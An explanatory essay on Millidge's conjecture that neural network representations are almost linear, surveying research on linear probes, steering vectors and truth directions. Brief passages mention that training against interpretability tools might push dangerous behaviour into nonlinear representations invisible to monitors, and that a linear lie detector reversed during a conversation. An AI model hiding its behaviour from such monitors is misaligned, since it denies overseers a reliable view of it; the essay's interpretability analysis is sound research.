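# Beren Millidge's conjecture that deep networks are secretly almost linear

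## What Millidge claimed, and what "almost linear" means

In April 2023 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge conjectured that the representations inside deep neural networks are almost completely linear, and so much less complicated than people think. A deep neural network is a function built from many layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear operation. Without the nonlinear operations, the layers together would amount to one matrix multiplication, which cannot even compute the exclusive-or of two bits. Because networks need these operations, it is natural to expect their representations to be complicated.

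*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* appeared on Millidge's personal blog on 4 April 2023 and then on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Millidge was then head of research at Conjecture, a London company, where he managed a small team working mainly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside large language models. He labelled the post "Pretty speculative" and called the evidence circumstantial.

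Millidge argued that neural networks are probably close to linear internally, because many simple linear tricks work on them better than anyone would expect if they were strongly nonlinear. If he is right, a researcher who finds the direction for a concept can measure how strongly the concept is present, amplify it, remove it, or mix it with others. Millidge gave the example of an internal lie detector. He thought alignment researchers had been too quick to treat networks as "giant inscrutable matrices" to fight against, and he called near-linear representations a "best case scenario for both interpretability and control". The main obstacle he saw was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

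### What is supposed to be linear?

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(kx) = kf(x) for any number k. (In practice, people also allow a constant offset.) ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It breaks the first condition because ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

For a given input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called an activation. An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and the dot product of an activation with it measures how far the activation extends that way. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the activations of successive layers form a running sum called the residual stream, which each layer adds to rather than overwrites. *Do Language Models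 Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives the stream after a layer as h + a + m, where h is the stream before the layer, a is the output of the attention part, which moves information between words, and m is the output of the feed-forward part (or MLP), which processes each position separately.

The definition of linearity doesn't specify what x and f are, and one of the first commenters on LessWrong asked Millidge what they were. At least four answers are possible.

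- The network is linear from input to output. Here x is an image or a text and f is the whole network.
- Each layer is nearly a linear map of the layer before. Here x is the stream at one depth and f(x) is the stream one layer later.
- Features are directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the input, such as sentiment, and the claim (the linear representation hypothesis) is that its strength shows up as distance along a fixed vector.
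- The output is nearly linear in the weights. Here the input stays fixed and the weights vary.

The last of these is the easiest to confuse with the others. A commenter gave the example of a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), which is linear in a and b but nonlinear in x and y. A network could similarly be linear in its weights but nonlinear in its inputs.

These claims are also largely independent of each other. For example, a layer might compute the exclusive-or of two bits, which no linear map can do, and add the result to the residual stream along its own direction. The feature would then be represented linearly even though the layer that computed it is nonlinear.

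Millidge listed 17 pieces of evidence. About seven concern features in a network's activations. Image generators have directions for sunglasses or long hair, and linear probes (linear classifiers trained on activations) find a fair amount of information. Collin Burns's method finds a direction for truth without labelled examples, and erasing a linear subspace often removes a concept. About eight concern weights. One can average the weights of different models, add up the changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning, or edit a fact with a very simple change to one matrix, and the resulting model still works. The other two are the success of linear methods in neuroscience and of linear maps between different models. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the maps from one layer to the next, and none of it concerns the whole network as a function of its input.

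### The objection, and what Millidge meant

In the LessWrong comments on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, one reader took the title literally. The reader called the circumstantial evidence "a big non sequitur" and the basic statement wrong, and proposed testing it on a trained image classifier. The test would compute f(kx) − kf(x) and f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) on real samples and check whether the differences are small compared with the typical distance between two outputs.

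It is a fair test of the input-output claim, though the first half is weaker than it looks. A ReLU network without constant offsets satisfies f(kx) = kf(x) exactly for every positive k, however complicated it is, so the test has to rely on additivity. But Millidge didn't hold the input-output claim. Millidge had already conceded in a footnote to the post that a completely linear network would be an expensive linear regression, and said in the comments that linearity of the literal input-output mapping "is clearly false".

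Millidge explained that he meant something like an encoder and a decoder with a linear space between them. A nonlinear function f turns the input x into a hidden representation z = f(x), and a second nonlinear function g turns z into the output. He conjectured that adding two z's, or stretching one along some direction, should produce an output in which the corresponding meanings are added or stretched. Another commenter had suggested that adding the hidden vectors for two objects in an image generator would produce a picture containing both, and Millidge agreed that this was the kind of linearity he meant.

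That answers the proposed test, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the argument is a non sequitur, because some argument is still needed to connect the evidence about weights to z. Millidge replied that an almost linear feature space is "reflected in" the linear-ish behaviour of both weights and activations. That is a hypothesis about a common cause, and the post doesn't derive one from the other.

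When pressed with counterexamples, including a study that found nonlinear components in how concepts are encoded, Millidge guessed that networks are "90% linear" in their feature representations, and called the figure completely uncalibrated. It isn't obvious what the 90% measures. It could mean that linear methods find 900 out of 1,000 features and miss the other 100 altogether, or that they recover 90% of every feature. The difference matters for a lie detector, because in the first case deception might be among the 100 missed features. Millidge himself worried that people may only be noticing the features that happen to be linear.

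Or it could be a share of variance, the usual statistical measure of how much of the spread in data a model captures. This would be the easiest to compute and probably the least informative. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the eight highest-variance dimensions out of 768 in the middle of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Those eight hold about 95% of the variance. But perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441, so most of what the model used to predict text was in the other 5%.

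Millidge's remark that getting "90% of the way to features" would be massive progress suggests he meant something like the share of features. Nobody can compute that share, because there is no list of all the features in a network.

### Linearity is cheap if the coordinates are free

A problem with the encoder-decoder picture is that a function can have a "linear latent space" between a nonlinear encoder and a nonlinear decoder, and this can tell us almost nothing about the function. For example, multiplication of two positive numbers is not linear, because doubling both inputs quadruples the output. But ab = exp(log a + log b), so we can multiply by taking logarithms, adding them, and exponentiating the sum. The logarithm is the nonlinear encoder, the exponential is the nonlinear decoder, and the only operation between them is addition, which is linear.

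Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, built a whole architecture on this trick. Their Linearizer computes

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)),

where g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks and A is a matrix. They then redefine addition so that "adding" u and v means computing g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v)), and redefine scaling by k as g⁻¹(k·g(v)). With respect to these new operations f is exactly linear. In the logarithm example, the new addition is ordinary multiplication and the new scaling is raising to a power, and it is easy to check that multiplication respects both: (ab)ᵏ = aᵏbᵏ.

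This rules out something, but not much. The inputs that a Linearizer sends to zero must form a subspace in the new coordinates, so it can't send exactly three points to zero. Yet Berman and colleagues prove that for any finite dataset, some Linearizer fits it to arbitrary precision. They also observe that when g_x and g_y are separate networks, they can absorb nearly everything in A, leaving a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that only sets the rank.

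This means we learn almost nothing about a particular network from the fact that it is linear in some coordinates. Linearizers are still useful because training builds the property in. In an image generator of this kind, 100 sampling steps collapse into a single matrix with almost no loss of quality (131 against 127 on a standard image-quality score where lower is better).

Interpretability researchers have found the same problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher maps the network's activations onto the algorithm's variables, swaps in values from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map may be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.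 In one experiment, they got a perfect score on an untrained language model with random weights. They also found that the map needed for a perfect score gets simpler as training goes on, which suggests that the simplicity of the map is the informative measure.

So Millidge's conjecture is substantive only if z is something the network computes, such as the residual stream at a particular layer, in the network's own coordinates or a linear transformation of them. The directions in z must also correspond to features that are meaningful to people or that matter for what the network does. He evidently intended both conditions, since he spoke of "natural" semantic features and of measuring directions while the model runs. Read this way, the conjecture is the feature claim, and it could be false.

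### Are the layers nearly linear?

A year after the post, a paper with a similar title seemed to confirm it. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested the layer-to-layer claim on the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others. They collected the stream before a layer in a matrix X, one row per token (a word or piece of a word), and the stream after it in a matrix Y. They subtracted the means, rescaled each matrix to total size 1, and computed

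score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²,

where A ranges over all linear maps and the double bars denote total size. A score of 1 means that some linear map predicts the next layer perfectly. The scores came out close to 1 in every model they tested, and they report 0.99 as the headline figure.

Most of that comes from the running sum. Suppose a layer adds to each stream vector a new vector at right angles to it and one tenth as long. If the stream vector has squared length 1, the output has squared length 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, by Pythagoras. If A only shrinks the old stream to the best size, it captures 1/1.01 of the output's squared length, so the score is at least 0.990. This holds even if the added vector is a highly nonlinear function of the input, or random noise. In general, such a layer scores at least 1/(1 + r²) when its contribution has relative length r, which is still 0.92 at r = 0.3.

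Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers contribute little compared with the size of the residual stream. When they subtracted the incoming stream and scored only what the layer had added, linearity fell significantly.

They also measured how the score changed during training. Average linearity fell during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of general text. It rose during fine-tuning on specific tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382, in all seven models and all four tasks. The two trends aren't quite comparable, because the pretraining figures include the running sum and the fine-tuning figures leave it out. The decline in pretraining might only mean that layers come to add longer vectors, but it doesn't support the idea that learning makes layers more linear. In another experiment, they trained a 650-million-parameter model with a penalty that unexpectedly made its layers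 less linear, and its average score on a set of language-understanding tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to two models that handle both images and text and reported almost perfect linearity, even with a second formula meant to exclude the running sum. Both results are weak evidence of linearity. The second formula measures how well a linear map predicts the difference between two successive layers but never rescales that difference, so when the difference is small, predicting zero already scores near 1. The text data also had only 1,563 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, and with fewer points than dimensions, a linear map can generally send the points to any targets.

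Better tests leave out the running sum and measure how much of a layer's own contribution a linear map can predict. The results vary widely. Salfati measured whole layers of Mistral 7B, a mid-sized language model, and found that the share of variance explained rises from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, tested only the feed-forward parts of three small models on text held back from the fit, and found values from about 0.2 to above 0.99, sometimes in neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and type of nonlinearity, yet the second layer scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. This suggests that training determines how linear a layer is, at least in models of this size.

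Even high scores can be misleading. The third feed-forward layer of GPT-2 scores 0.996, but Whipp found that nearly all of that score comes from a single dominant direction. For the median output coordinate, the linear map explains only 16% of the variance.

Another way to test a layer is to replace it with its best linear approximation and measure how much perplexity rises. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one feed-forward part at a time. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first feed-forward part raised perplexity by 513%. Salfati replaced the whole last layer of Mistral 7B, which raised perplexity by 1.71 points. Replacing five layers raised it by 151 points, since each replacement changes the inputs on which the later fits depended.

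Linear behaviour on a single input is easier to achieve. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a single text, a linear map can reproduce the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3 to about one part in a million, but each text needs its own map. Similarly, the product ab becomes the linear map b ↦ 3b when a is fixed at 3.

The layer-to-layer claim is therefore false in general, though many individual layers are close to linear. This does little to weaken Millidge's conjecture, which needs features to lie along directions but doesn't need layers to be linear maps. For the same reason, the 0.99 figure doesn't support it.

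### Early reception

In October 2023 a LessWrong essay, *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, credited Millidge with a strong case that networks are almost linear. It listed recent successes in alignment research and noted that nearly all of them looked for linear representations. It argued that simple methods had gone further than expected and deserved more attention, though its author thought all of them were still far from sufficient.

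A commenter there asked whether anyone had a measure of how linear a model's representations are. Researchers could use such a measure to compare models of different sizes and judge whether methods that rely on linearity will keep working as models grow. The commenter passed on a suggestion from elsewhere to pick a feature such as sentiment, train a linear classifier to read it from the activations, and use the classifier's accuracy as the measure. Someone else wanted a stricter test that would erase the feature's direction and check whether the network could still use the concept, including after further training.

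## Whether networks store concepts as directions

The sentiment classifier and the erasure test both examine one feature at a time. The general claim behind them, the linear representation hypothesis, is older than Millidge's post. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors a language model learns for words roughly satisfy equations such as king − queen = man − woman. If so, adding one fixed gender vector should turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". But the pattern is inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogies of this kind but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

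Elhage and colleagues popularised the modern version of the idea that networks store concepts as directions in 2022, in a study of superposition in toy networks. One survey counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, the year of Millidge's post, and 447 in 2025.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Millidge's claim that networks are "almost" linear falls between the two. He conceded that some features are nonlinear, so a single counterexample doesn't refute his claim. A list of linear features doesn't establish it either, because the nonlinear ones must also be rare or unimportant.

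Lee and colleagues argue that testing such a claim requires first specifying the model, layer, feature and data. There are then two separate questions. The first is whether a linear probe can predict the feature from the activation h, meaning that for some matrix W and offset b, the average error of Wh + b is below a chosen tolerance. The second is whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, a researcher changes the activation as if the feature had another value and checks whether the output changes to match. A successful probe answers only the first question, since information can be present in an activation without affecting the output.

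### What linear probes find

Whether a network appears to store a concept as a direction can depend on how researchers describe the concept. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, and trained linear probes to read the board from its activations. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

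The gap makes sense because the players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. Whether a piece is black depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and whether that player is black. Combining these two bits takes an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute. So a failed probe may only mean that the researcher probed for the wrong feature. But if researchers can keep redescribing a feature until a probe succeeds, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

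Millidge also cited the linear maps that researchers have found between the activations of different models. If one model stores a feature as a direction and the map is accurate, the other model does too. But a linear map could also match two models perfectly if they shared the same nonlinear code, so these maps are weaker evidence than they seem that networks store concepts as directions.

The evidence is better on when linear representations appear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map (with an offset) from the activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, to the activation for the object, such as the trumpet. How reliably edits based on the map changed the model's answer as intended correlated strongly with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training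 data (r = 0.82). In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B, the maps worked consistently once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about one to two thousand times. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, the figure was about 4,400. The pattern already held at the earliest checkpoint they tested, after 41 billion tokens, so frequency seems to matter more than the stage of training.

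Relations below the threshold often lacked a good linear map, and the relation between companies and their chief executives had one of the worst. Lee and colleagues point out that models can still learn this relation well, so the linear method misses facts that the network contains. If the same holds for features other than facts, linear tools are most likely to fail on rare ones, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect unusual kinds of misbehaviour.

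### The weekday circle

The best-known counterexample to the strong form is how language models represent weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded features that split into independent parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, and features whose parts never occur together. Weekdays and months scored well on both criteria, and their activations lie in calendar order around a circle.

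We can work out what this means for an ideal circle. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and put day a at the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). Then

- Monday is at (1, 0)
- Wednesday is at (−0.223, 0.975)
- Thursday is at (−0.901, 0.434)
- Saturday is at (−0.223, −0.975).

The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.223, 0.975), and the vector from Thursday to Saturday is (0.678, −1.409). Both represent "two days later", yet they are 154 degrees apart, so no single vector moves every day forward by two. The sum of Monday and Wednesday is (0.777, 0.975), which points in the direction of Tuesday. This is an exception to the composition Millidge described, in which the sum of two activations carries both meanings.

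But linear tools can still do a lot here. Two linear coordinates hold the day, and a linear classifier can read it without error, because the dot product of a day's point with itself is 1 and with any other day's point is at most 0.623. There is also a linear map that advances every day by two, namely the rotation

(x, y) ↦ (−0.223x − 0.975y, 0.975x − 0.223y).

This works only for a fixed number of days. If the number of days is also an input, computing the new position requires multiplying the sines and cosines of the two inputs: cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, where a is the starting position and b is the number of days, both written as angles.

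The circle refutes the strong form if a "direction" has to be a single line, but not the version in which each feature occupies a small linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the latter sense. The circle would also pass the formal test for linearity in Lee and colleagues' survey, since W can have two rows, although the survey lists it as a counterexample.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", overwrote the circular coordinates of "Monday" with those of another day, and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

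Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, not by rotating the circle of months. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a months question into a plain sum, the model output numbers such as 14 and never a month. The circle of months for the answer doesn't appear until layers 22 to 25. The addition does use circles, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

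It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

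That last result supports Millidge's conjecture, since time of day has its own direction. Another finding by Gupta and colleagues also supports it. When they made a prompt less clear about which of two days it meant, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved about a quarter of the way towards the centre. Each day therefore looks like a direction, with confidence as the distance along it. However, the seven directions overlap heavily, so pushing an activation towards Monday also pushes it towards Sunday and Tuesday.

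### A code that linear probes cannot read

A stronger counterexample comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same space, scaling each one according to its position in the sequence.

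Decimal notation works similarly. The number 0.472 holds the digits 4, 7 and 2. We can change the 7 to an 8 by adding 0.01, but we can't read the 7 by multiplying 0.472 by anything. We have to identify the 4 and subtract it first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because we have to remove each layer before we can see the next.

They tested three hypotheses by editing the final state and checking whether the network then output the edited sequence. The table shows how often the edits worked.

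| Units in the network | A linear subspace for each symbol | A linear subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This refutes the strong form even if that form allows features to occupy subspaces of several dimensions. It does little to weaken Millidge's conjecture, because linear subspaces become dominant as the networks get wider. Language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have to store far more than nine symbols, so it isn't clear which row of the table they resemble.

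### How many features fit?

Superposition could let a network store more features than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, the overlaps between their directions cause only small errors.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, made this precise by separating two things that people often run together. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some probe vector bᵢ recovers zᵢ. If bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the probe returns

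bᵢ·h = zᵢ + the sum over all other features j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

and the second term is interference. Suppose that at most k features are active, with strengths of at most 1. If every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k, the total error is below ε. With ten active features and a tolerance of 0.1, the overlaps must stay under 0.01.

Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read them all linearly, and that the number of dimensions can't be much smaller. For a fixed k, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features. So a layer can hold exponentially many features in superposition and still allow them to be read linearly.

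Linear reading needs more dimensions than nonlinear reading, however. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activation needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions when k of m features are active. If ten times as many features are active at once, linear reading needs about a hundred times the dimensions and the nonlinear decoder needs about ten times. A network that is short of dimensions could therefore benefit from a code that linear probes can't read. The onion code is an example, since writing a symbol approximately adds a fixed vector, but reading one is nonlinear.

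The proof also shows that the vector for reading a feature can differ from the vector for writing it. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap a lot, but the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still recover both features exactly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector.

### Why would networks be linear?

Millidge offered several reasons why networks might be nearly linear, and most of them were a sentence or two long. (One of them, the neural tangent kernel, is about weights and belongs with the evidence from editing them.)

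The first item on Millidge's list was that most natural abstractions are "linear and compositional in some sense", to which he added "(why?)". A commenter on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* suggested that this is because distant parts of the world are often nearly independent given a few summary variables. The probabilities of independent parts multiply, so their logarithms add, and a good summary of the whole is then roughly a sum of summaries of the parts. The commenter warned that the approximation is very loose. The argument also doesn't show that each concept has a direction, only that information adds up across parts of a system.

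The training data seem to shape the geometry of a network's representations without always making it straight. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this symmetry makes word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle. It also explains why historical years form a smooth curve and why a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities.

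The way language models make predictions also involves logarithms, and it gives a tighter argument for linearity. At the last layer, the log of the odds of "queen" against "king" is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector, the difference between the output vectors for the two words. A concept that multiplies those odds by the same factor in every context must therefore add the same amount to that dot product. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue from a simple model of language that training to predict the next word and the bias of gradient descent together promote linear representations. But Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

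*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) adds that the objective favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, this preference depends on the product of the two. This fits the frequency thresholds for facts, and I think it is a more promising explanation than anything on Millidge's list.

Millidge also argued that training favours simple solutions and that linear solutions are simple. But how simple a representation is depends on the task. For modular arithmetic, a circle is simpler than a line, and Engels and colleagues cite work showing that small networks that generalise well on it learn circular representations.

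Millidge's argument from generalisation and compression has a similar problem. The smallest recurrent networks repeated 95–97% of new sequences perfectly using an onion code, so generalisation doesn't require linear features. Garg and colleagues' result is evidence against the compression part, since nonlinear decoding packs the same features into fewer dimensions.

Another of his reasons was that modern activation functions such as ReLU are almost linear. Csordás and colleagues used the same strongly curved gate functions in their recurrent networks at every width. The wide networks learned linear subspaces anyway and the narrow ones didn't, so in this case width mattered and the activation function didn't determine the outcome.

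A commenter proposed that linear codes are the most robust to interference. Suppose overlapping features add an error of 0.1 to a reading. A linear response is then off by 0.1 whatever the strength of the feature, while a quadratic response is off by 0.21 at strength 1 and by 1.01 at strength 5. Millidge liked the idea and added that a network that only memorises can tune a nonlinear code around each example, but one that generalises has to work despite some interference. The commenter had no proof, and the sparse decoder shows that linear reading isn't the most robust method in general. It may still be close to the best that one layer can do, because Garg and colleagues proved that giving a probe an offset and an activation function doesn't significantly raise the number of features it can handle.

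In December 2023 Millidge returned to the question with an argument he called highly speculative. He proposed that gradient descent is a weak optimiser that makes progress only where the problem is already smooth and nearly convex. A large network has an enormous number of subspaces of weights, and in a few of them the problem has this form. Training improves those few, while the rest contribute random noise that averages out. On this account, we see linear representations because gradient descent couldn't have found any others.

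This would explain why wide networks are more linear, since they contain more subspaces to try. But gradient descent found the onion code, and in the smallest networks it found nothing else. The argument also moves from weights to activations, although a problem can be easy to optimise in the weights without the resulting features lying along directions. Millidge acknowledged that other hypotheses make most of the same predictions.

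### What linear tools would miss

The last item on Millidge's list was the possibility that the whole conjecture is wrong because people perceive only the linear features and miss the rest. He added that training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations, where the tools can't detect it. A commenter similarly suggested that machine-learning researchers may see everything as linear because they know linear algebra extremely well.

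The recurrent networks show how linear tools could miss a feature. Csordás and colleagues tested two linear hypotheses on the smallest networks, and both scored close to zero. They kept looking because the networks could repeat the sequences and so had to be storing the symbols. They found the code after noticing that the gates closed gradually. Researchers studying a language model often have no such clue, so they may not notice when linear tools miss a feature.

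Millidge returned to this worry in December 2023, writing that researchers may be describing activations as a linear part plus a lot of noise when the activations consist of a linear part, a nonlinear part and a little noise. A linear fit that explains most of the variance can't rule this out, because the small remainder may be the important part, as it was in Salfati's experiment on GPT-2.

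## Reading and steering behaviour along a direction

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge predicted that directions would give researchers internal lie detectors and strong control over what networks do. Both are harder to achieve than a successful probe. A lie detector has to keep working in conversations unlike those its designers used to find the direction. Control requires the rest of the network to respond predictably when the activation moves along the direction.

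Researchers usually control a model's behaviour with a steering vector. To make one, they collect pairs of texts that differ in some behaviour, such as the same question followed by either a flattering or a frank answer. They record the activation at one layer at the end of each text, then subtract the average for the frank answers from the average for the flattering ones to get the vector v. While the model runs, they replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength of the steering.

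Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors a₁, …, aₘ. Then

v = Δ₁a₁ + … + Δₘaₘ,

where Δᵢ is the average difference in feature i between the two groups of texts. So v is a pure flattery vector only if the two groups differ in nothing but flattery. If the flattering answers are also longer, v will contain some length as well.

Ideally, the effect of steering would be proportional to α and the same in every context. Let m(h) be the log of the odds of the flattering answer against the frank one. We want

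m(h + αv) = m(h) + cα,

with the same constant c for every text. This requires that m has no curvature along v and that its slope along v doesn't depend on h. At the last layer both are true, apart from a final normalisation step, since log-odds there are linear in h. At earlier layers, they depend on everything the network computes afterwards.

### What the residual stream does not guarantee

People often justify steering by saying that the residual stream is linear. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that this guarantees nothing. A late activation is the sum of what the earlier layers added. But if we add a steering vector v halfway through, every later layer receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so the final activation is not the old sum plus v, or plus any simple function of v. Hewitt points out that a network without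 residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, since each activation is one times the latest layer's output plus zero times every earlier layer's output.

Steering can fail badly even in a toy example where the stream is a single number x and a later layer adds −2·ReLU(x − 1). The output is x when x ≤ 1 and 2 − x when x > 1. If x starts at 0, adding 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding 2 leaves it at 0. If x starts at 1, adding 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same steering vector therefore has opposite effects in two contexts, and doubling it can cancel its effect.

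Hewitt concedes that steering often works to some extent. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which additive changes work well. But he argues that such methods should be trusted only on experimental evidence, because the architecture gives no reason to expect them to work.

He says the same of the logit lens, another item on Millidge's list. The logit lens applies the model's final word-prediction step to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. It often gives sensible words, but it would be valid in general only if the middle and last layers were linearly related. A commenter on Millidge's post, who had studied directions for gender, doubted how well the lens works. The commenter thought the best direction for a concept probably turns slightly at each layer, so that directions 15 layers apart have a cosine similarity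 below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). If so, a concept could have a direction at every layer but no single direction for the whole network.

### Finding a direction for truth

Millidge's lie detector had a precedent in contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method takes a question, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the activation for each. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the statements are true. Training minimises

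(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over many questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

The method was appealing because logical consistency might distinguish truth from the other features in a network. But in May 2023 Scott Emmons showed that most of the method's performance comes from the contrast pairs. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, does about as well without using consistency.

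This partly supports Millidge, since truth must be a prominent linear feature for such a crude method to find it. But the method finds whatever feature is most prominent. Burns and colleagues therefore remove the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts before training, because it would otherwise dominate. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

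### When the truth direction reverses

The most troubling experiment so far for linear lie detectors tested whether a truth direction stays accurate during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions on basic science and other topics, gave the model each question once with each answer, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer to predict whether the answer was factual.

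Lampinen and colleagues first told the model, in a short script, that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on generic questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's readings reversed too, so it classified false answers as factual. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To separate the two, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, so that the new probe had to recognise true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

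They then replayed two conversations that the model hadn't written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For each set of questions, they computed a margin score by subtracting the probe's score for each non-factual answer from its score for the factual one and adding up the differences. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores are swapped, it contributes −3.

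The margin for generic questions stayed roughly stable in both conversations. But for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the margin became negative, even with the improved probe. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, but only to 95% on the generic questions.

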